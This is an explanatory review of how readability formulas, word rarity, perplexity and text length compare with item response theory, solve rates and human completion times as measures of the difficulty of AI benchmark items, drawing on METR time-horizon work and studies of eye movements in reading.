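# Surface text statistics as proxies for the difficulty of AI evaluation items

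## What the surface measures count and why evaluators use them

A test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of items, which are single questions, prompts or tasks. They range from school arithmetic to dangerous requests that the system should refuse. People who build a test or interpret its scores often need to know how much its items differ in difficulty. They can measure this directly by giving the items to many people or models and counting how many succeed, but that takes time and money, and a new test has no results yet. Without such results, evaluators use surface measures, which are numbers computed from an item's text alone, without any attempt to solve it. Examples include syllable counts, sentence length, word frequency, how well a language model predicts the text, and the length of the whole text. Education researchers have long disputed whether surface measures can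 stand in for difficulty, and the same dispute has arisen more recently in AI evaluation.

A surface measure, such as the number of words in a sentence, is a property of the text and is the same for every reader. Difficulty also depends on who attempts the item. Long division, for example, is hard for a seven-year-old and easy for a calculator. Any estimate of difficulty based on answers is therefore specific to a population. This applies both to a solve rate, which is the share of a stated group that gets the item right, and to a difficulty parameter from item response theory, a family of statistical models fitted to tables of right and wrong answers. A surface measure is tied to a population only if it was calibrated on a particular group of readers.

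### The four measures

For the most familiar readability formula, those readers were sailors. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 US Navy enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals, with an average length of 170 words. They blanked out every fifth word and asked the sailors to restore it. A standard reading test placed each sailor at a school grade, and a passage got the grade at which half the readers restored at least 35 percent of the missing words. Regression then supplied the weights for two counts:

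grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Users take the Flesch-Kincaid grade level as the number of years of US schooling a reader needs. Kincaid and colleagues warned that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade. The error seems to be larger than that, since across their own 18 passages the formula misses the tested grade by about two grades on average, and by more than four for a passage on rope. The result also depends on how the software handles details, such as how many syllables it counts in a numeral and whether it treats the point in "3.5" as the end of a sentence.

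Lexical rarity is a measure of how uncommon a text's words are in some reference collection of texts. A usual definition is the negative mean log frequency,

rarity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(w)

where N is the number of words in the item and p(w) is the share of the reference collection that word w makes up. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, quote counts from a collection of 5,088,721 words of American school English, and these give a feel for the scale. "People" occurs 7,989 times, which makes its rarity 6.5 in natural logarithms. "Helplessness" occurs four times and comes out at 14.1. "Girlish" does not occur at all, so its rarity is infinite until the analyst decides on some small frequency to give to absent words. "Sentence" occurs 3,122 times, presumably because schoolbooks talk about sentences a good deal, and a collection of newspapers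 or computer code would rank it differently.

How the analyst combines the word frequencies matters as much as the collection they come from. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, add up the negative logs without dividing by N. Their score therefore grows with every extra word, even a common one, and repeating a text doubles it but leaves the mean unchanged. Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *Curriculum Learning and Minibatch Bucketing in Neural Machine Translation*, scored each sentence by its rarest word. The sum, the mean and the rarest-word score are all called word rarity or word frequency, but they can put the same items in different orders.

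Perplexity brings in a language model, which assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The measure is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

with N now the number of tokens. If a model gives two tokens the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely choices each time. Higher values mean that the model predicts the text worse.

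A text's perplexity depends on which model scores it. *Supervised and unsupervised neural approaches to text readability* (Martinc, Pollak and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) describes earlier work by Petersen and Ostendorf, who trained some models on an adult encyclopaedia and adult news and others on simplified versions of both. They expected an advanced text to have low perplexity under the adult models and high perplexity under the models trained on simplified text. Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If two models both give a whole question a probability of one in ten thousand, the perplexity is 10 for the model whose tokeniser cuts it into four tokens and 6.3 for the one whose tokeniser cuts it into five. Perplexity also doesn't rise steadily with reading level. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) notes that simplified texts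 with a restricted vocabulary can have higher perplexity than advanced academic prose, because they are unlike the text the models were trained on.

The length of an evaluation item can mean the length of its question (including the options in a multiple-choice test), of its answer, or of a worked solution, which is often available. Only question length is strictly a surface measure, because measuring the answer requires an answer key and measuring a worked solution requires that someone has already solved the item. Solution length may well say more about effort than question length does, but it is a different kind of evidence, and if a study reports an effect of "length" without specifying which one, readers can't tell what was measured. The same ambiguity arises in translation. Kocmi and Bojar tried both the length of the sentence to be translated and the length of its translation, whereas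 Platanios and colleagues considered only the length of the sentence to be translated.

A text's length in tokens also partly measures how rare its words are. The tokeniser that Kocmi and Bojar used keeps frequent words whole and breaks less frequent ones into pieces, so a text with rare words has more tokens than a text with the same number of common words.

### A hard question in easy words

The question "How many primes lie below one million?" is one sentence of seven words and ten syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 10/7 − 15.59, or 4.0, the reading level of a nine- or ten-year-old. But to work out the answer, 78,498, by hand, one would write down the numbers up to a million and strike out the multiples of every prime up to a thousand.

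An office might phrase the sum 17 + 3 as "Determine the total number of certificates held by the municipal authority following the addition of three supplementary certificates to the seventeen certificates previously registered." This single sentence has 24 words and 58 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 58/24 − 15.59, or 22.3, which corresponds to more years of schooling than a doctorate usually takes.

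| Wording | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many primes lie below one million? | 7 | 10 | 4.0 |
| How many primes exist below one million? | 7 | 11 | 5.7 |
| How many primes lie below 1,000,000? (numeral counted as one syllable) | 6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| What is seventeen plus three? | 5 | 7 | 2.9 |
| The certificates sentence | 24 | 58 | 22.3 |

The plain and official wordings of the same addition problem, whose answer is 20, score more than 19 grades apart. The table also shows that the formula is unstable on short texts. In a seven-word question, one extra syllable adds 1.7 grades, as when "exist" replaces "lie" in the prime-counting problem. Kincaid and colleagues calibrated the formula on passages about 24 times as long, where one syllable barely changes the score, but many test items are only a sentence or two long.

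The other measures are not much better. The certificates sentence is more than three times as long as the question about primes, and its summed rarity is higher only because of that length. Its mean rarity might not be higher, since a third of its words are "the", "of", "by" and "to", while "primes" is an uncommon word in a very short question. But the score won't reflect the work of counting primes, whichever reference collection is used.

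The prime question is only seven words long, but its difficulty depends on who answers it. A child with a pencil would not finish it. A programmer could answer it with a few lines of code and a short wait. Someone who has seen the number before could recall it, as might a language model if the number appeared often enough in its training data.

### From schoolbooks to training data

Researchers invented these measures to grade books. Anderson and Davison trace the method to the 1920s, when Thorndike's 1921 word list gave researchers the first large-scale count of English vocabulary. In 1928 Vogel and Washburne took 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked, and compared features of the books with the children's reading scores. Their formula counted the different words in a sample, the prepositions, the words outside Thorndike's 10,000 most frequent, and the clauses. Its predictions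 correlated 0.85 with the average scores of each book's readers.

Two formulas of 1948 set the pattern for later ones. Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, combined sentence length with syllables:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A high score here means an easy text, whereas a high score on the Navy's grade level, which uses the same two counts, means a hard one. The question about primes scores 78.9, and the certificates sentence scores −22, below the bottom of the scale. Dale and Chall kept sentence length but replaced syllables with the share of words missing from a list of words that American fourth-graders could reliably understand. Flesch had also tried word lists, but he recalls in *How to Write Plain English* that he "got nowhere" with them on adult reading matter, so he turned to word length. Each method has its own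 weakness. For word length, Martinc and colleagues give the example of "television", which has many syllables but is well known to most small children in a home with a television.

Predicting the difficulty of test items was harder than predicting that of books, since a reader can understand a question completely and still not know the answer. Some early researchers allowed for this. Nungester and King (1978), in *Multiple Regression Procedures for the Prediction of Item Difficulties*, used readability counts alongside features of the mathematics, such as whether a problem involved fractions. Drum, Calfee and Cook (1981) used only surface features of the passages, question stems, right answers and wrong options in standardised reading tests. According to the summary by Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, those features accounted for about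 three quarters of the variation in the share of test-takers who answered correctly. Such measures suit reading tests especially well, however, because reading the text is a large part of the task. Freedle and Kostin (1992), in *The Prediction of GRE Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages*, later analysed 244 items from the American graduate admissions test, treating questions about main ideas, inferences and explicit statements separately.

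Machine learning developers also use these measures for curriculum learning, in which they train a model on easy examples first and hard ones later. This requires a way to sort millions of examples by difficulty. Kocmi and Bojar sorted 48.6 million English-Czech sentence pairs into bins by length, or by whether every word was among the 5,000 most frequent, the next 5,000 and so on, and gradually added the harder bins to the training. Several of these orderings improved translation quality by up to about one point of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Kocmi and Bojar acknowledged that it was not clear which examples are easy or hard for a translation system.

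Platanios and colleagues defined the difficulty of a sentence as either its number of words or the summed rarity of those words. They chose length because early errors in a long sentence carry over into what follows, and rarity because the system has few training examples of a rare word. Ordering the training sentences by difficulty reduced training time by up to 70 percent. *Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) later sorted test sentences in a similar way, dividing a translation test set into equal thirds by sentence length and by word frequency and reporting scores for each third.

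Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, applied the practice to the general training of language models. From 15 candidate measures they kept six that overlapped little with one another, including Flesch's reading ease, the number of tokens, perplexity and the average number of tokens per word. One of their criteria was that a measure be easy to compute. When they ordered the data strictly by reading ease, the model at first did worse than one trained on shuffled data. Ordering by perplexity helped early and hurt later, and they suspect that a lot of the high-perplexity text is noisy rather than hard.

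A curriculum that orders sentences by length or rarity succeeds if training goes faster or the final model is better. Either can happen even if the sentences ranked "hard" are not the ones the model gets wrong, so these successes don't prove that length or rarity measures difficulty.

### Why evaluators use them, and what a proxy needs

Surface measures are appealing because they are quick to compute. Platanios and colleagues could score up to 20,000 sentences a second for rarity and 150,000 a second for length, with 8 gigabytes of memory. At those rates, scoring a benchmark of ten thousand one-sentence questions takes less than a second. Perplexity requires more resources, since a model has to process each text, but still far fewer than collecting answers. Wang and colleagues describe the normal route in educational testing, where new items go out to test-takers in field trials and reviewing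 the resulting statistics may take months or even a year. Anybody can also recompute a formula and see where the number came from. Thieffry and Martinc note that formulas are insensitive to syntax, cohesion and density of meaning, but still dominate applied research.

Evaluators use these measures in several ways. They may select only the hard questions from a large pool of candidates, or split a finished benchmark to see whether a model that does well overall does much worse on the harder part. They may also match two sets of items for difficulty, so that a gap between the scores cannot be attributed to one set being harder. Testing organisations have the same need when they build parallel forms of an exam, and Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting difficulty estimates before any trial. When a model's score drops on a new version of a test, evaluators can check whether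 the new wording is longer or more unusual than the old.

To pick or sort items, it may be enough that the measure correlates with difficulty, whatever the reason, but to explain a drop in scores, the measure has to identify a cause. Anderson and Davison complained that publishers confused the two when they treated a readability formula as a model of what makes a text hard, and so split sentences and replaced long words.

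A surface measure tracks item difficulty for the right reason only if two things are true. Items that score higher on it must be harder for the people or systems in question to read or process. Solvers who get an item wrong must also do so because of that added difficulty, not because of something else the item requires.

The first link can fail for rare words. Anderson and Davison cite an estimate that printed school English contains about 240,000 different words, of which some 139,000 are derivatives and compounds whose meaning a reader can work out from the parts. "Unladylike", for example, occurs twice in five million words of school text, but hardly anyone who knows "lady" and "like" has trouble with it. The share of such words rises as words get rarer. Anderson and Davison conclude that long, rare words are mostly not hard, except for children who have trouble breaking a word into its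 parts. The link can therefore hold for some readers and fail for others on the same text, so there is no reason to assume that it holds for a language model because it holds for those children, or the reverse.

The second link fails for the certificates sentence. The sentence probably does take more effort to read than "What is seventeen plus three?", so its grade of 22.3 reflects a real difference, though a greatly exaggerated one. But after reading it, a solver only has to add three to seventeen. The primes question is easy to read, and all of its difficulty lies in working out the answer.

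Both links are most plausible when the task is to process the text itself, as in translation or reading comprehension. When the text only states the task, as in mathematics, programming or factual recall, evaluators need to justify the second link in each case.

A surface measure can also predict difficulty when neither link holds. Suppose a benchmark's writers use long questions for advanced topics and short ones for elementary topics. Length will then correlate with failure even if no solver has trouble following a sentence, and this may be good enough for sorting items within that benchmark. But the correlation depends on the writers' habits. Another team with different habits, or a language model that rewrites every question to the same length, can remove it without making any item easier.

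## Difficulty measured from answers: item response theory, solve rates and completion times

Testing whether a benchmark's longer questions are harder requires a measure of difficulty based on attempts to answer them. The simplest such measure is the solve rate. If 30 of 40 models answer an item correctly, its solve rate is 75 percent.

That figure depends on the 40 models as much as on the item. The question about primes would have a solve rate close to zero among seven-year-olds and close to 100 percent among programming students with laptops. The rate also depends on conditions such as whether the students may use the laptops and how long they have. Solve rates can be compared only if they are reported with the group and the conditions.

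A further complication is that the same language model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), which relates models' results to human working time, counts a model as solving a task if it succeeded in at least half of its recorded runs. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a benchmark of command-line tasks that AI agents had attempted several times. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in five runs out of ten counts the same as one that never fails, and a solve rate computed from single runs would differ.

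### From an answer table to a difficulty scale

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. In this invented example, 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
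| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solve rate | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability (θ) equals the item's difficulty (b) has an even chance of answering correctly. A test-taker with θ = 1 has a 73 percent chance on an item with b = 0 and a 27 percent chance on an item with b = 2. Neither θ nor b can be observed directly, so a fitting program estimates them by finding the values that make the answers in the table most probable, often with prior assumptions about how abilities and difficulties are distributed.

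The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the probabilities of a correct answer stay the same. Evaluators can therefore interpret a difficulty of 2 only by comparing it with other values from the same fit.

Items 3 and 4 in the table have the same solve rate, but the two highest scorers solved item 3, while item 4 went to the highest scorer and to one of the two lowest. Item 3 seems to separate strong models from weak ones better. The two-parameter model represents this with a discrimination a for each item:

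P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, the test-taker at θ = 1 has a 12 percent chance of answering the item with b = 2 correctly, down from 27 percent with a = 1, and an 88 percent chance on the item with b = 0, up from 73 percent. A large a makes the item behave almost like a threshold. If a is 0, the chance is 50 percent for everyone and the item provides no information about ability.

Some fits go further. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a four-parameter model with a guessing rate c, below which the chance of success never falls, and a "feasibility" d, which it never exceeds:

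P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a four-option multiple-choice question, c might be 0.25. If d is 1, the test-taker at θ = 1 then has a 45 percent chance of correctly answering an item with b = 2 and a = 1, and much of that chance comes from guessing.

### When the solve rate is enough

If every test-taker attempts every item, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as the solve rate does. Raising an item's difficulty b lowers every test-taker's chance of success, and so lowers the expected number of right answers. The maximum-likelihood fit makes each item's expected number of right answers equal its actual number. An item with fewer right answers therefore gets a higher b, and items with the same number, such as items 3 and 4 in the table, get the same b.

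Solve rate and the item response theory difficulty b space items differently. Suppose that all the test-takers have an ability of 0. An item that half of them solve has b = 0, an item that 10 percent solve has b = 2.2, and an item that 1 percent solve has b = 4.6. The first two items are 40 percentage points apart in solve rate and the last two are nine, but the distances in b are about the same. A rank correlation between text length and difficulty is the same whichever measure an analyst uses, but an ordinary correlation may differ because it depends on distances.

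In the two-parameter model, even the order of difficulty can depend on the test-taker's ability. If item 1 has b = 2 and a = 0.5, and item 2 has b = 1 and a = 2, test-takers with ability 0 solve item 1 27 percent of the time and item 2 only 12 percent, although item 1 has the higher b. Test-takers with ability 3 solve item 1 62 percent of the time and item 2 98 percent. An item's b is only the ability at which test-takers solve it 50 percent of the time.

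IRT is most useful when test-takers have attempted different items. If strong models (θ = 2) attempt an item with b = 2, and weak models (θ = −1) attempt another with b = −1, both items have a solve rate of 50 percent. But the weak models would solve the first item only 5 percent of the time, and the strong models would solve the second 95 percent of the time. If some models have attempted items of both kinds, the fitting program can use their answers to place all the items on one scale. Without this overlap, the answers provide no evidence of how the two groups compare.

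AI benchmarks seldom have complete tables, partly because of cost. Ge and colleagues give $350 to $500 as the average price of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects. An agent here is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Different leaderboards seldom list the same agents, but they do often list the same models or the same scaffolds in other combinations. Ge and colleagues therefore split an agent's ability into two parts:

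P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

This joins leaderboards that have hardly an agent in common, provided that a scaffold adds about the same amount to every model.

### Human working time as a third yardstick

IRT difficulty is measured on an arbitrary scale, so it is hard to explain what a difficulty of 2 means. Human completion time is easier to understand because it is measured in minutes and hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, based its "time horizon" on it. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent.

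Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR got its numbers for 228 software tasks. Software engineers worked on each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR kept the times of the successful attempts and combined them with the geometric mean. The AI systems then attempted the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same automatic scoring. For each system, METR fitted a curve to the results:

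log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(human time)

This is an IRT model in which the logarithm of human time replaces b. The 50 percent horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero, which was about four minutes for GPT-4. If β were 0.6, GPT-4 would succeed on about 77 percent of one-minute tasks and 35 percent of eight-minute tasks.

Using human time in this way assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises regularly with the time people take. BRIDGE tested this by estimating the difficulty parameter b from the models' answers alone and comparing it with human completion times. Liu and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to the combined results from several benchmarks, including 170 METR tasks with known human times. They expected b to rise linearly with the logarithm of human time because of the trend METR had found. If the ability of the best models rises steadily over the years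 while the length of the tasks they can do grows exponentially, then ability should rise linearly with the logarithm of task length.

The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.81, so difficulty accounted for 81 percent of the variation in log human time. Each additional unit of b corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. A two-unit gap, as in the worked example, corresponds to about five times as much, for example 50 minutes instead of 10.

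Liu and colleagues then used the line to estimate human times for benchmarks that METR had not timed. Annotators had already sorted the tasks of SWE-bench Verified into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median BRIDGE estimate rose from each band to the next. A simpler method based on the share of models that solved each task underestimated the times. Estimates that two language models made from the task descriptions clustered too close to the middle of the range and separated the longer bands poorly.

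A second check compared BRIDGE's estimates with first-solve times on Cybench, a set of tasks from computer security competitions. A first-solve time is the time the quickest human solver needed, whereas METR's times are averages over hired engineers. BRIDGE came within a factor of two for 92.3 percent of the tasks, but R² was only 0.45. That is surprisingly low, since first-solve times in the whole benchmark run from under five minutes to over 24 hours, and errors of a factor of two should be small compared with that range. The likely explanation is either that the compared tasks covered a much narrower range, because Liu and colleagues left out every task that no model solved, or that a few of the misses were very large.

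Some of BRIDGE's benchmarks are linked by few models. Of the 14 models listed with results on METR's tasks, six also have results on SWE-bench Verified, one has results on Cybench, and none has results on the other two benchmarks, which therefore connect to METR's human times only indirectly. Liu and colleagues tested how well the fit withstands missing data by deleting answers at random. The new difficulties had a rank correlation with the old ones of 0.97 after half of the answers were deleted, and 0.94 after 70 percent were. This suggests that the fit tolerates scattered gaps, but the test doesn't cover the possibility that the six models linking METR's tasks to SWE-bench Verified are unusually good at one of the two, which would shift all the difficulties of one relative to the other.

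Nguyen and Fithian used data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a curve where Liu and colleagues had fitted a line. They found that difficulty for AI rises roughly linearly with log human time for very short tasks and again for long ones, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single line can fit well over a range from seconds to many hours and still be wrong in the middle. This matters when evaluators compare a surface measure with human time, because tasks that take people 4 and 25 minutes may be equally hard for a model.

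### METR's suite and the shortage of hard tasks

METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, when they were doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its task suite with a larger one, and its estimates for the same models changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

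The enlarged suite soon had too few long tasks as well. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. In March, Cotra (2026) called the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves most of the items, its estimated ability depends on the few it fails, and the suite had few very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, added that the human times for the long tasks were more often guesses.

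In November 2026 METR published results on new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from METR's tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The update included more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

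Difficulty is harder to measure for very long tasks and for open-ended ones. Two successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed. IRT requires a table of successes and failures, but in a newly designed evaluation with open-ended tasks, someone has to judge what counts as a success, and a stricter panel of judges would make the same task harder.

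### Where answer-based measures go wrong

Measured difficulty depends on other scoring rules as well as the judges' strictness. For MLE-bench, which consists of data-science competitions, Liu and colleagues counted three levels of success as separate tasks: a valid entry, an entry better than the median, and a medal. They estimated that a medal would mostly take a person between 4 and 64 hours, and a valid entry much less, in some cases under a minute. All three tasks have the same competition description, so every surface measure of it is also the same. Ge and colleagues note that the automatic tests in agent benchmarks sometimes let underspecified solutions pass. Stricter tests would lower the solve rates for the same tasks.

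A wrong answer key has the opposite effect. If the key to the question about primes gives 78,499 instead of 78,498, every solver who counts correctly is marked wrong, the solve rate drops to almost nothing, and the item looks like one of the hardest in the test. GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, was found to contain flawed reference answers of this kind. Ge and colleagues point out that the tests in agent benchmarks sometimes check for things that the task description never mentions, and they cite an estimate that such faults can throw off measured performance by up to 100 percent.

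The extra parameters can help find broken items. If strong models do no better on an item than weak ones, its discrimination should be low. In the four-parameter model, an item that even the best models fail can get a low feasibility. But feasibility may also be low because the item is too hard for every model in the pool, so someone has to read the item and work out the answer to check whether it is broken.

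Fitted difficulties are of little use for an item that nobody has solved. If ten test-takers with ability 0 all fail, the one-parameter model gives this result a probability of 93.5 percent when b is 5 and 99.95 percent when b is 10. A larger b always fits better, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite, and any finite estimate a program returns depends on its prior assumptions. Item 5 in the invented table might be slightly too hard for model A or might be an open problem in mathematics, and the answers don't show which. Items that everybody solves have the same problem in reverse, because a smaller b always fits better.

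Liu and colleagues dropped the unsolved Cybench tasks for this reason. This was sensible for their fit, but it removed the items that evaluators may most want to know about and left a biased sample of the benchmark. A correlation between length and difficulty that uses only the solved tasks cannot show whether the unsolved ones are longer.

Small groups of test-takers make all the estimates unstable. Zhou and colleagues fitted four parameters to each of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using answers from 12 models. With 12 test-takers, an item can have only 13 different solve rates. If its true solve rate in a large population of similar models is 50 percent, the observed rate will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Twelve models can also produce only 4,096 patterns of right and wrong answers, so on average about ten items share each pattern, and items with the same pattern can't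 be distinguished from the answers.

Zhou and colleagues checked the stability of their difficulty estimates by refitting the model on random subsets of the items. With 30, 50 and 70 percent of the items, the new estimates had correlations of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.95 with the original ones. They consider this highly stable, though it is odd that the correlation was lower with 50 percent of the items than with 30 percent. Replacing the 12 models with 12 others would be a more important test, because the number of models limits how much can be known about a single item.

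Adding test-takers doesn't always solve the problem. BRIDGE used well over a hundred models and agents, but seven of the agents run on Claude 4 Sonnet, which is also included by itself. If that model has a gap in its knowledge, all eight may fail the same item. Treating their results as independent makes the estimate of the item's difficulty look more certain than it is.

The IRT models in this section also give each test-taker a single ability. Suppose eight programmers and two lawyers attempt one item on memory allocation and one on contract law, and each person solves only the item in their own field. The solve rates are 80 and 20 percent, and a one-parameter fit gives the contract law item the higher difficulty. With eight lawyers and two programmers, the result is reversed. When a single ability explains the answers, IRT difficulties from different groups should agree apart from a shift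 of the scale, which is one of the main attractions of the theory. Zhou and colleagues say that this assumption of a single ability generally holds for language models. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for departures from it by including an extra term for each family of related tasks and treating repeated runs of one system on one task as correlated.

Human completion times also have weaknesses. METR's times came from about four attempts per task, and an expert supplied the time for the 29 percent of tasks that had too few successes or no valid measurement. The recorded times also come only from successful attempts. If two engineers finish a task in one hour and four hours, and two others give up after eight, the geometric mean of the successes is two hours. The arithmetic mean would be 2.5 hours, and higher still if it included the failures. People may also fail because they lack a reason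 to persist. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR plays down its data on how reliably people succeed because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

Two reanalyses estimate how much these problems affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. By contrast, METR (2026), in a note on modelling assumptions, estimated that random noise in the human times had inflated the 50 percent horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from 0 to 60 percent was possible.

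The doubling time is much steadier and moved by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more of METR's data.

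### Errors of measurement and errors of subject

Most of these faults have a remedy, at least in principle. More test-takers reduce the uncertainty, correcting the answer key fixes a faulty item, stronger models will eventually solve some items that nobody solves now, and more timed attempts can replace an expert's guess. The estimates then get closer to the items' difficulty for a stated group under stated conditions. An evaluator can make these improvements without knowing why an item is hard, because the table records a solver's failure whether the cause was a rare word or a long calculation.

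A surface measure has hardly any error of this sort, since a recount gives the same number. But it counts a feature of the text, not difficulty, and counting more carefully won't change that. Only a comparison with answers can show how closely the count tracks difficulty, so researchers can use solve rates, IRT difficulties and human completion times to check surface measures, but not the reverse.

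Noise in the answers lowers the measured correlation between a surface measure and difficulty. Suppose that difficulties estimated from two separate groups of similar test-takers correlate at 0.64. A surface measure whose true correlation with difficulty is 0.5 will then show a correlation of only about 0.4, because noise of this size multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. Some of the weak correlations between text and difficulty may be weak for this reason, and readers can judge whether they are when studies report how reliable their difficulty estimates are.

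Systematic faults can instead create a correlation. The writer of a long problem has more chances to make a mistake in the reference answer, and a long description of a software task leaves more room for a mismatch with the tests. If longer items do have more faulty keys, length will predict measured difficulty even where it has no effect on the solvers, and collecting more answers will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

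## Exam questions answered by students

Exam boards have both the wording of their questions and many students' answers, so exams are a natural place to test surface measures. The evidence that these measures track ease of reading is mixed but fairly encouraging. The evidence that harder reading leads to wrong answers is weak outside language tests. Researchers have mostly studied these two links separately.

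### Do the measures track ease of reading?

Kincaid and colleagues fitted their formula to sailors' success in restoring missing words, and most later formulas are also based on some kind of comprehension score. In *Surprisal Takes It All*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) object that such a score also depends on how hard the comprehension task is. They measured ease of reading from eye movements instead. In their data, 360 adult native English speakers read 162 paragraphs from Guardian news articles. Each paragraph had an original version and a simplified one written for language learners, and each reader saw only one of the two. Simplification cut the average sentence length from 20.8 words to 16.9.

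The main analysis covers the 180 people who read the paragraphs before seeing any question, with 30 readers for each version. For each sentence, Gruteke Klein and colleagues computed the number of words read per second, the average time the eyes rested on a word, the share of words skipped, and the number of backward jumps per word. They then correlated the difference in each measure between the original and simplified sentence with the difference in readability score. Because both versions have nearly the same content, differences in topic difficulty can't explain the correlation.

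The readability formulas were moderate to poor predictors. The best traditional formula, the Coleman-Liau index, did better than three modern formulas built from richer linguistic features. But average word length, average word frequency and average surprisal mostly did as well as Coleman-Liau or better. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the word given the preceding words. Surprisal was the best predictor of skipping and backward jumps, and predicted the other two measures about as well as word length did. Most of the formulas had no significant correlation with backward jumps.

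Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so the two measures rank texts the same way. The original articles had an average surprisal of 5.01 and the simplified ones 4.77, or perplexities of about 32 and 27. The effect on readers was also small. Simplification cut reading time by 12 milliseconds per word, and only 42 percent of the participants read significantly faster.

These results support word-level measures more than they support the formulas. However, the comparison may slightly favour word-level measures, because all four eye measures are averages over words. At a constant reading speed, a 40-word sentence takes about twice as long to read as a 20-word one, and none of the four measures would reflect that difference.

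The choice of language model also affects how well surprisal tracks reading ease. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used a very small model, with 70 million parameters, and then compared 32 models of up to 13 billion. In an expanded version of the study, which added people reading English as a second language, they found that across different texts, surprisal from models that predicted text better correlated more weakly with reading ease. The choice of model made much less difference when they compared two versions of the same text. The questions in a benchmark are different texts, so perplexity from the best model available may be a poorer guide to how easily people read them than perplexity from a small, old model.

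Martinc and colleagues found that the relation can reverse. They correlated perplexity with the reading levels that editors and publishers assigned to texts in three English collections: Newsela (news rewritten for different school grades), OneStopEnglish (news rewritten for adult learners) and WeeBit (educational articles for different age groups). A positive correlation means that texts for more advanced readers had higher perplexity.

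| Measure | Newsela | OneStopEnglish | WeeBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, network trained on Simple Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Perplexity, same network trained on ordinary Wikipedia | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Perplexity, BERT | −0.67 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
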